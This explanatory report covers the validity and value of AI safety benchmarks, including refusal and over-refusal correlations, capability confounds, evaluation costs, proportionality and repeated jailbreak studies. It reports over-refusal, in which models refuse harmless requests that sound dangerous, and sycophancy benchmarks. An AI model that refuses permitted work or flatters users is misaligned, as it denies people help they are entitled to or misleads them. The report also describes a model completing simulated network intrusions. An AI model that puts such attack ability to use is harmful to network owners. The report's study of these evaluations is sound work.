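Psychologists have long had to work out whether two questionnaires measure the same trait. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two main requirements for a measure. It has convergent validity if it agrees strongly with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different concepts. A refusal test should therefore correlate more strongly with other refusal tests than with maths tests. If it correlated at 0.8 with both, there would be little reason to think it measured refusal in particular.

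Desai and colleagues applied these ideas to their 56 benchmarks, of which 17 tested capabilities and 39 tested safety. They grouped benchmarks with similar stated purposes under a shared label, such as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal". They then ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. The models ranged from Llama 2 to DeepSeek V4-flash, and many were small, so the results may not fully apply to today's leading systems.

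The researchers dropped four benchmarks because they were saturated and four more because problems with answer formats had distorted the rankings, which left 48. For every pair of benchmarks, they computed Spearman's correlation between the two model rankings.

Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated consistently, and their average correlation was 0.29 higher than that of safety benchmarks with the same label. Within the refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful content) labels, correlations between pairs of benchmarks were often close to zero or negative. However, reasoning and knowledge tests correlated about as strongly across the two labels as within each, so those labels hardly distinguished the tests.

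Scores on refusal and over-refusal tests correlated at −0.42. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that sounded dangerous. At a correlation of −1, one test would be redundant because its ranking would be the reverse of the other's, but at −0.42 the two rankings share less than a fifth of their variance, so a refusal test is a poor substitute for an over-refusal test. The correlation was weaker among models released since October 2024 (−0.30) than among older ones (−0.51), perhaps because developers have become better at avoiding the trade-off.

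The format of a test also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues distinguished multiple-choice tests, short answers that must match a key, and free answers that another language model grades. They ran a regression to see what made two benchmarks correlate. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they grouped the tests into only two formats, those graded by a language model and all others, sharing a format had an effect of 0.526 and sharing a concept had no positive effect.

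Those coefficients probably overstate the effect of test format, because almost all the tests graded by a language model were about refusal or over-refusal, which makes format hard to separate from subject. Bias tests give cleaner evidence. BBQ's questions about gender and race ranked models more similarly than two different benchmarks about gender did. On average, the correlation between one benchmark's scores for different groups was 0.72 higher than the correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same group.

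BBQ accuracy is also the clearest case of a misleading label. Its average correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Many BBQ questions ask which of two people has some trait when the passage doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose the stereotype because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Someone who already has reasoning scores will learn less from BBQ accuracy than they would expect from a bias score, and will still know little about other kinds of bias. Some model releases include no other bias score.

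The same analysis can support an evaluation's label for what it measures. For example, OR-Bench's over-refusal score was much closer to other over-refusal tests than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

The weak correlations among safety tests have two plausible explanations. Some of the tests may be poor, or a word like "bias" may cover several properties that have little to do with one another. Desai and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, and they warn against treating a low correlation as proof that a test is badly built. Research on manipulation gives some support to the second explanation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Zaman and colleagues that tested six models in six environments built within a single framework. The average correlation between rankings was only 0.055, and Zaman and colleagues concluded that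 models have no stable tendency to manipulate. Six models is a small sample, but if the conclusion is right, a test in one setting can't replace a test in another, even if the two have similar names.

### Comparing answers item by item

Two tests can produce similar rankings even if models succeed and fail on them for different reasons. To look for this, Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to individual questions, using a simple model from educational testing:

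P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of a question and θ is how much of some underlying trait a model has. The trait is called latent because nobody observes it directly. The analyst estimates θ from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers pooled the answers, hid a fifth of them and tried to predict the hidden ones twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ per model for each benchmark. If both benchmarks measure the same trait, using separate θs should hardly improve the predictions.

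They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows how much AUC rose when each benchmark had its own trait.

| Benchmarks compared | Gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two capability tests with the same label | 0.012 |
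| A reasoning test and a knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 0.010 |
| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 0.062 |

All the gains are small, so comparing rows is more useful than looking at any single figure. Safety tests with the same label gained more than twice as much from separate traits as capability tests did, which agrees with the rankings. The gain for refusal and over-refusal may partly reflect a limitation of the method, because the single-trait version assumes that a higher θ helps on every question and so can't represent cases where doing better on one test means doing worse on the other.

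The two methods sometimes give different results. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, ranked models fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.57. But the gain from separate traits was 0.063, about as large as for refusal and over-refusal. An analyst who looked only at rankings could have concluded that CALM mostly duplicated the reasoning benchmark.

This check requires every model's answer to every question, and the answers must be clearly right or wrong. Only 37 of the 48 benchmarks qualified. Outsiders usually have only total scores for private evaluations.

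### Safety scores that follow general ability

Two safety tests may correlate only because more capable models do better on both. Ren and colleagues measured this effect two years before Desai's study. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model. To do this, they used the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models (71% in this case). They then correlated the capability scores with the scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher safety score always meant a safer model.

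| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions whose passage gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Questions whose passage doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
| TAP attacks | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
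| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to general ability, which creates a risk that developers will present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

Capability scores predict a typical model's rank quite well on ETHICS and even better on WMDP, so tests at both ends of the table can be redundant. But the WMDP prediction will fail for a model whose developer has removed dangerous knowledge or trained it to refuse, and such a model is the one most worth testing. In Desai's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions. Each refusal was scored as a wrong answer, so the model's low score reflected its refusals more than its knowledge.

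Desai and colleagues confirm the general finding with more and newer models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts. The average difference in correlation was only 0.04, though it was about the same for older and newer models. They don't give a new estimate of how many safety benchmarks mainly track capability.

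The two studies seem to conflict on bias. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that most of their bias tests were only weakly related to capability, while Desai and colleagues (2026) found that BBQ accuracy was correlated with reasoning. Much of the difference probably comes from how they used BBQ. Ren and colleagues analysed its two halves separately and got very different results for each, whereas Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy across both.

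An analyst can remove the effect of general ability before comparing two tests. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated general ability from nine benchmarks outside their set, subtracted the part of each score that it predicted, and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.25. The correlation between ERQA and EmbSpatial fell from 0.73 to 0.20, so most of their agreement came from general ability. The correlation between the two pointing benchmarks stayed at 0.80, which suggests that they test the same skill. Desai and colleagues did not make this adjustment and list it as future work.

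The original correlation is the relevant one for predicting a result without running the test, because the prediction can rely on general ability. The adjusted figure is better for deciding whether two teams have built the same test.

### Noise, saturation and the choice of models

Random error makes two tests look less alike than they are. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models, and the rest is noise. Analysts can estimate it by running the test twice on the same models, or by splitting the questions into two halves and comparing the results. A standard formula then estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

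corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.60. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.60 / √(0.75 × 0.60), or about 0.89. This suggests that the tests measure nearly the same thing, even though they seem to share only about a third of their variance before the correction. In that case, the money for a new test might be better spent on adding questions to the old one.

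The correction depends heavily on the reliabilities. If they were 0.90 and 0.80, the corrected correlation would be only 0.71. The correction is also only approximate for rank correlations.

Benchmark papers rarely provide the data that the correction requires. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used statistical tests when comparing models. Navasardyan and Davtyan had no repeated runs, and they acknowledge that their least predictable benchmarks may just be noisy. A low R² is therefore weak evidence that a test adds something new, unless its builders also show that its results are stable.

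Saturation has a similar effect. Chance differences in scores decide the order of the models, so the ranking won't match any other, and the test looks distinct even though it no longer separates the models. Desai and colleagues treated a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best model and the median model was less than 5% of the possible range. Their sample included models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so some benchmarks that didn't count as saturated may still be useless for comparing today's best systems.

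The choice of models can change the sign of a correlation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared resistance to harmful agent tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark with the ability to recognise safe behaviour on R-Judge. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models.

A wide mix of weak and strong models tends to raise correlations, because almost any test can separate the extremes. Two highly correlated benchmarks may therefore not favor the same model when a buyer is choosing between two of similar strength. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that a single component explained 95% of the variance in scores on cybersecurity benchmarks, which suggests heavy overlap. Yet two benchmarks that both test vulnerability scoring (rating how serious a software flaw is) ranked the same 10 models quite differently. Their agreement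 was 0.29 on Kendall's τ, a measure based on how often two tests put a pair of models in the same order. Ignoring ties, they agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated tests.

Samples of recent models are usually small, which makes low correlations hard to interpret. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks covering three types of risk. Overall agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than random rankings would give. This fits the paper's suggestion that the benchmarks measure independent aspects of safety, but with only 12 models, two tests with a true correlation of 0.4 could easily show no correlation.

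### Same ranking, different failures

Even a high and reliable correlation between two safety tests doesn't show that one can replace the other. For example, one jailbreak test might use role-play while another translates harmful requests into rare languages. Models with more safety training may resist both kinds of attack better, so the two tests could rank 20 models identically. But a developer who ran only the role-play test would not learn before release which languages defeat its model's safeguards, and fixing the role-play failures might not fix the others.

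Rank correlations also don't measure the size of the problem. Attacks might succeed 2% of the time on one test and 40% on another, with every model in the same order on both. If a developer will release a model only when the rate is below 5%, the two tests lead to opposite decisions. OpenAI's and Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests of GPT-6 Astra differed in this way, but by a smaller amount.

A correlation found in existing models can also stop holding, because a developer may train the next model on the kind of questions one test uses. The score on that test will then rise whether or not the model has improved on the other. A high correlation is therefore a good reason to drop one of the two tests when the aim is to compare models, but a much weaker reason when the aim is to find faults in a new one.

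### One name, several measurements

All of these checks assume that a benchmark's scores come from the same procedure, which is often untrue. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, the general knowledge test. The difference of about 15 points came from using different harnesses. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, more than two dozen harnesses exist, and scores on nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 points.

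That is larger than many of the differences between models that people use benchmarks to detect. If half of a benchmark's scores come from one harness and half from another, the ranking may partly reflect which harness each model ran on. A planner who finds an old score for the same model on the same benchmark should therefore check how the earlier team produced it before deciding that a new run would be redundant.

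Small choices about answer formats can cause large differences in scores. Desai and colleagues compared their scores with those from HELM, an established evaluation project, on 14 shared benchmarks. HELM gives models a few worked examples before each question, while Desai's team gave none. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks but only 0.25 on the other four. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets, but the researchers also looked at the answers and found the cause of the low correlation. For example, the instructions for bAbI, a reasoning test among the four, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required two. Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

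The scoring rule can change what a test measures even when the answers stay the same. R-Judge asks models to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. F1, a common score, gives no credit for correctly recognising safe behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that a system that always gives the same label would score 0.69 on F1, higher than five models that can tell safe from unsafe. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem in tests of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same MMLU questions, one calibration measure correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and another at 0.20.

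Anyone comparing results from two evaluations with the same name needs to know the version of the questions, the prompts, the settings, and how answers were extracted and scored. Published results often omit these details. IBM Research reports that in the Every Eval Ever database of about 230,000 results, model providers disclosed settings such as temperature (how random a model's output is) less than 25% of the time and named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time.

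## Estimating what one more evaluation would add

A planner can calculate the value of information from expected losses. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define it for someone who wants to keep expected losses low:

value of a result = lowest expected loss without it − lowest expected loss with it

Someone who already holds result A and is considering a test that would give result B needs the marginal value instead:

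marginal value of B = value of A and B together − value of A alone

Amin and colleagues wrote these formulas for people who take advice from an AI system, such as doctors making a diagnosis, but they apply to any two sources of evidence. The value is never negative for someone who uses results correctly, because they can ignore a result that doesn't help. The formulas leave out the cost of the test, so the planner has to subtract it.

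### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would cause a loss of 100, counting harm to everyone, not only the developer. Adding the safeguards would cause a loss of 20, and we assume for simplicity that they prevent all of the harm. With no test, the expected loss is 10 without the safeguards (0.10 × 100) and 20 with them, so the developer releases the model without them. It should add them only if the chance of danger rises above 20%.

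Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, it would flag 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones. A flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous, so the developer adds safeguards. A model that passes has a 2.4% chance, so the developer releases it as it is. The expected loss is now:

0.17 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.4

The test is worth 10 − 5.4 = 4.6. Even a perfect test would be worth only 8, because the developer would still pay for safeguards on the 10% of models that need them.

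A second test of equal quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, gives these results for the same 1,000 models:

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Chance of danger | Better choice | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag the model | 64 | 9 | 88% | Add safeguards | 1.46 |
| One test flags it | 32 | 162 | 16% | Release as it is | 3.20 |
| Neither flags it | 4 | 729 | 0.5% | Release as it is | 0.40 |

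The losses add up to 5.06, so the second test is worth 5.4 − 5.06 = 0.34, about a fourteenth as much as the first. It changes the decision only when the first test flags the model and the second clears it, so it is worth nothing after a pass and 2 after a flag. The developer should therefore wait for the first result before paying for another test.

An exact copy of the first test, with the same errors on the same models, would always give the same result, so it could never change the decision and would have no value.

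### When someone may already have the result

An outside team often can't tell whether the decision-maker already holds a private result. If q is the probability that they do, the new test is worth:

(1 − q) × 4.6 + q × 0.34

This value is about 1.6 at q = 0.7 and about 0.8 at q = 0.9. If the private test would have made the same errors as the new one, the second term is zero and the value at q = 0.7 falls to 1.4.

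Developers' frameworks and system cards help an outsider estimate whether somebody has run a test, but the q in this formula also depends on who makes the decision. It is 1 for a developer with a private result and 0 for a regulator who can't see that result. The same new test is then worth 0.34 to the developer and 4.6 to the regulator, if the regulator can require safeguards. The 4.6 also assumes that the developer hasn't already acted on its private result. If the developer is releasing the model as it is because it passed the private test, the chance of danger is already only 2.4%. A flag from the new test would raise that to 16%, which is still too low to justify safeguards, so the new test would be worth nothing.

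### Changing the prior and the stakes

The figure of 0.34 depends heavily on the starting numbers. The next table keeps the cost of safeguards and the quality of the tests the same.

| Chance of danger before testing | Cost of an unsafe release | Value of first test | Added value of second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 100 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
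| 10% | 500 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 10.7 |

The original example is close to the worst case for a second test. With a prior of about 12%, one flag and one pass would leave the chance of danger at exactly 20%, where the developer is indifferent, so the second test would be worth nothing. Its value rises on either side of that prior.

In two rows, the first test has no value alone but is useful when paired with a second. At a prior of 2%, a flagged model has only a 14% chance of being dangerous, so the developer adds safeguards only after a second flag. When an unsafe release causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss after one pass is 24, so the developer adds safeguards whatever the test finds. Two passes reduce the expected loss to about 5, so the developer can release the model without safeguards. Amin and colleagues prove that a signal's marginal value can be any multiple of its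 value alone, however large.

Higher stakes also change when a second test is useful. With the loss set at 500, all of the second test's value comes from cases where the first test cleared the model, because a flag from the second test would now justify safeguards. A team that retested only flagged models would gain nothing. This matters most in biology, where SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that wrongly ruling out a danger is far worse than a false alarm.

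### Errors that two tests share

Most pairs of tests fall somewhere between independent and exact copies. If the second test reproduces the first test's verdict in a share c of cases and is independent in the rest, its value in the original example is (1 − c) × 0.34, or 0.17 when c is one half. Two good tests will agree because both are right, so a high correlation between their scores doesn't establish that c is high. The planner needs to know whether the tests are wrong about the same models, for example because both use the same weak prompts.

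A second result can leave people worse off if they overlook the errors it shares with the first. Suppose the chance of danger is 60% and an unsafe release causes a loss of 100. One pass lowers the chance to 25%, which still justifies safeguards, and two independent passes would lower it to 7%. If the second test is a copy, the chance stays at 25% after both passes. A developer who treats them as independent will drop the safeguards and raise its expected loss by 2.4. Amin and colleagues call this mistake "correlation neglect" and find that it can make an informative signal harmful.

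A planner who wants independent errors can look for levels of danger that existing tests cover badly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests as a detection rate r(u) at each level of danger u. If a model has reached level y and the decision-maker cares about a threshold y*, then:

chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y

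If r is 0.5 throughout, the tests have a 39% chance of detecting a model one unit past the threshold and a 78% chance of detecting one three units past it. Adding enough independent tests to double r would raise those chances to 63% and 95%, but copies of existing tests would not change r. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing money between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that both ranges are covered. Their model ranks all dangers on a single scale and leaves out false alarms, so it can help evaluators choose where to add a test but can't tell them how much the result would be worth.

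### What evaluations cost

Published evaluation costs range from a few dollars to a few million. The figures below come from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) and METR's post on biology trials (2026). GAIA and PaperBench test general ability rather than safety, but safety tests of AI agents involve similarly long runs.

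| Evaluation | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | One attempt at one task, with up to 50 million tokens (pieces of text) | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| GAIA, a test of AI assistants | One agent on 165 tasks | $140 median, $2,829 maximum |
| PaperBench, in which agents replicate AI research | One agent on 20 papers | About $9,500 |
| VCT, a virology test | The benchmark itself | About $0.4 million |
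| LAB-Bench, a biology test | The benchmark itself | $2.9 million |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | 153 novices over eight weeks | $1.9 million |

The cheapest row understates the cost of a reliable estimate, which AISI says requires many tasks and several attempts at each. A hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 at the average price. Repeated runs also reveal failures that a single run misses. The compute bottleneck article cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs.

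Some new tests are expensive to build. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, excluding the cost of writing a harness.

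SecureBio says a biology benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a well-powered trial costs millions. METR's figure for LAB-Bench is far above that range, so the cost gap may be smaller than SecureBio suggests. The gap in running costs is clearer, because every trial needs new participants. Active Site's trial also took four people more than a year, and METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

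If one unit in the worked example stands for $1 million, the second test is worth $340,000. That would pay for many runs of an existing benchmark, but not for building another VCT to inform this one decision. A first test is worth $4.6 million, enough to cover a trial like Active Site's if the trial performed as well as the invented test. With a q of 0.7, the value falls to $1.6 million, which is less than the trial would cost. The break-even point is a q of about 0.63. A benchmark that several developers use on several models can justify a much higher building cost, because each decision it informs adds to its value.

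Evaluators can reduce running costs, but some ways of doing so discard information needed for safety decisions. Ndzomga found that using only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and kept the agents' ranking mostly intact. Predictions of their scores were much less reliable, especially for agents built with unfamiliar software. Someone choosing between agents can therefore use the shorter test, but a developer checking whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs both the score and the hardest tasks, which this method discards.

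High prices also limit who can check a result. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running the most expensive model once on a software benchmark with images cost more than $2,200. *The Price of Progress* (2025) concludes that such costs make independent and academic testing unaffordable and have favoured private firms with enough capital.

### Proportionality

A regulator who requires an evaluation must also consider whether the burden on the developer is fair. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies a three-part principle of EU law to this question. Both lead authors work at the European AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

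**Suitability** requires an evaluation to provide a minimum level of useful information about the risk. The evaluation should be realistic, closely tied to the risk, scientifically rigorous and sensitive enough to detect changes in performance. A saturated benchmark is not sensitive enough, and neither is one so hard that every model scores zero.

An evaluation is **necessary** only if no other evaluation would be at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation, and any intrusion into the developer's business, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

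**Balancing** means comparing what an evaluation would reveal with the burden it would impose. An evaluation can be the least burdensome way to learn something and still be too burdensome for what it reveals. Whether the burden is justified depends on how dangerous the model seems, how confident the regulator is in that estimate, and the size of the developer.

Mougan and colleagues picture the available evaluations on a graph of burden against effectiveness. The necessary evaluations form a frontier, along which more informative evaluations are always more burdensome. Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier.

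They illustrate the approach with the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three evaluation methods:

| Method | What it adds | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | A simple screen that points the model to code containing planted flaws | Low set-up and running costs |
| BountyBench | Conditions closer to an expert's work and a wider range of tasks, which help show where a model fails | Several systems to set up, and higher running costs |
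| CyberGym | More numerous and varied flaws, realistic attacks from start to finish, and stronger statistics | Apparently the highest of the three |

All three methods include evaluations on the frontier, so none can be ruled out as unnecessary. A regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval, because a model that fails with so much help probably can't mount a real attack. Success is only weak evidence of danger, so if the model does well, the regulator might then require one of the other methods.

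Starting with a cheap screening test works if the test rarely misses a dangerous model. The hypothetical test in the worked example misses 20% of dangerous models, and when the stakes were high, a second test was most useful after a model had passed the first. HonestCyberEval's hints should make false passes rarer, but only if the tester gives the model enough time and compute. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate on a budget of 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

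The comparison is also entirely qualitative. Mougan and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote HonestCyberEval, give no dollar costs or measured information values for the three methods, and they say researchers still have to develop ways to compare costs and information values. For now, a regulator can use the framework to put its questions in a sensible order, but not to settle a close case. The framework also compares types of evaluation in general, so a test on the frontier can still be redundant for a particular model if the regulator already has the result.

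### What the simple formula leaves out

The figure of 0.34 is based on the assumptions that the first result was reported honestly, that both tests are equally good and that the model hasn't changed. A repeat is often more valuable when these assumptions don't hold.

A developer has an interest in its own results. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's score on a test of a dangerous capability while the capability itself keeps growing. Suppose half of the flags in the worked example reach the regulator as passes, and the regulator knows this. The developer's report is then worth 2.3 instead of 4.6. An independent second test is also worth 2.3, almost seven times its original value.

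The outside test has to be good to provide that value. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks, and often share one access point with strict usage limits. If such limits meant the outside test caught 50% of dangerous models instead of 80%, its value would fall from 2.3 to 0.7. Outside testers can also be only partly independent. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers because developers give access voluntarily.

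Better elicitation can make a repeat valuable even when it uses the same tasks. AISI and Irregular ran their private cyber tests with much larger budgets than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the worked example, suppose a rerun with a larger budget catches three quarters of the dangerous models that the first run missed and otherwise gives the same results. Missed dangerous models then fall from 2% of the total to 0.5%. The rerun avoids an expected loss of 1.5 but adds 0.3 in safeguards, so it is worth 1.2. An independent test only as good as the first run would be worth less, even though it would share fewer errors with that run. AISI notes that larger budgets may help less outside cybersecurity, and that METR's results suggest they don't help on every software task.

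Models also change, sometimes without a new name, so a decision-maker who relies on an earlier result may underestimate the current model. In an earlier AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training), it completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

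Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, estimate how quickly evidence goes out of date. They studied 2,611 scored recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. After about five weeks, unexplained changes in its reliability could be as large as the biggest change they had seen from a deliberate update. The estimate is imprecise and comes from one commercial product, so it shouldn't set the timetable for safety tests. Their formula for the best interval between tests is more widely useful. When sampling error is small, it is:

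interval = √(2c / kv)

Here c is the cost of a round of testing, k is the cost of being uncertain about the system and v is how fast the system drifts. A test that costs four times as much should run half as often.

Developers already allow for gaps between tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting a safety buffer, measured in months or in additional computing power, so that testing can identify the risk before a model reaches the dangerous level. For biology, METR proposes that developers run benchmarks on every release while a separate team runs laboratory trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean. Four leading models came out during Active Site's trial, so a trial for every release would be impractical. METR's proposal works only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models that anyone can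 download.

Repeating an evaluation also reveals trends that no single result can show. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on the same simulated networks and found that performance rose steadily with the computing power available for each attempt. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, so it can study how far freely downloadable models trail the leading closed ones. Defenders could use that lag to estimate how long they have before an ability becomes available to everyone. Because a trend informs many later decisions, calculating an evaluation's value for only one release misses this benefit.

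A trend is useful only if the measurements are comparable. Two of Zhang and Esposito's reviewers scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations apart, more than the agent's estimated improvement of 0.53 over five months. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores stopped rising. The researchers could correct for this because both reviewers had scored some of the same batches. A safety team that changes its graders should have the old and new graders score some of the same answers.

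Finally, some repeat evaluations serve people who have no say in the release. Customers, journalists and legislators may reasonably distrust a company's account of its own model, and a published independent result gives them something else to rely on. That can matter even when the second result matches the first, a case where the simple formula gives a benefit of zero.

### Findings that nobody acts on

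All of these values depend on someone responding to the result. Zhang and Esposito prove that if a company can't make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation has no gross value and the company loses the cost of the evaluation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about dangerous-capability tests, whose results may be accurate but overridden by other priorities.

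Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worries that people build evaluations because they feel that something must be done, and that many proposed evaluations wouldn't lead to a useful response. He thinks someone who doesn't know what action a test should lead to would often do better to work that out first. He also expects model releases, demonstrations and minor disasters to prompt more action than evaluations do.

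The worked example can include his objection. If the developer acts on a flag with probability a, the first test is worth a × 4.6. At a = 0.1 that is 0.46, and most of the effort that might go into a better test should instead go into making the developer more likely to act on a flag.

A further test can itself raise a, the chance that the developer acts on a flag. Suppose a developer would act on a single flag half the time, but on two flags from independent testers 90% of the time. The first test is worth 2.3 and the pair is worth about 4.4, so the second adds about 2.1 instead of 0.34. This is the strongest argument for replicating a disputed result. It does not support retesting a finding that everyone accepts and nobody intends to act on.

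Another reply is that a result can be useful without deciding a release. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), most of whom come from technology companies, distinguish between learning from an experiment and deciding whether to launch a product. They still want each evaluation to have a clear role in decisions, but that role may be to help engineers find and fix a weakness.

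Active Site's trial changed some people's beliefs about biological risk. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that novices with access to AI models were not significantly more likely to complete the main set of laboratory tasks than those who had only the internet. METR says this surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range once people had seen the result and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also said that if a later repeat found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely. A repeat could change beliefs a great deal, though none of these accounts identifies a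 release decision that the first trial changed.

SecureBio argues that people who dismiss evaluations altogether are demanding better evidence than the field can produce at its current costs and pace of releases. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to wait for laboratory trials, but it doesn't address Ngo's concern about what happens once there is a result.

Evaluators and developers can address that concern before testing begins. Gekker and colleagues advise them to agree on the danger threshold while designing the evaluation, so that they don't argue about it once the score is known. METR wants companies to work out which trial results would trigger new safeguards, and to build those safeguards early. Filters for dangerous biology and chemistry questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company starts building them only after a worrying test result, it may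 have to delay the release or go ahead without them.

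## Repeated jailbreak studies

Once a company builds filters for dangerous questions, people inside and outside the company test whether they can get past them. These jailbreak studies are probably the most repeated kind of safety evaluation, because anyone who can use a model can run one.

### Who repeats them

Developers test the safeguards of each new model. OpenAI reported jailbreak tests in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, and eleven weeks later it reported more in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Contractors such as Gray Swan run private tests before release, and AISI has tested more than 30 models. Bounty programmes pay outsiders for jailbreaks that work, so they produce a list of faults to repair rather than a measure of how often attacks succeed. Academics mostly run public test sets on models they can access. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, for instance, covers GPT-5.2 and Gemini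 3 Pro, which their developers had already tested.

There seems to be no reliable count of published jailbreak studies, or of how many use the same models and requests. The best clue is the number of citations to AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests from 2023, which Solanke puts at more than 2,600. Many of those papers will have cited AdvBench without running it, so the number is a better measure of how well known AdvBench is than of how much work is duplicated.

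Researchers also keep testing the same older models. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested Meta's Llama 2, a model from 2023, on 50 AdvBench requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also tested Llama 2, partly to re-examine two earlier studies that had used it. They had to run new experiments because earlier teams hadn't logged enough detail for reanalysis, so better records would have prevented some of the repetition.

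### One set of answers, three rates
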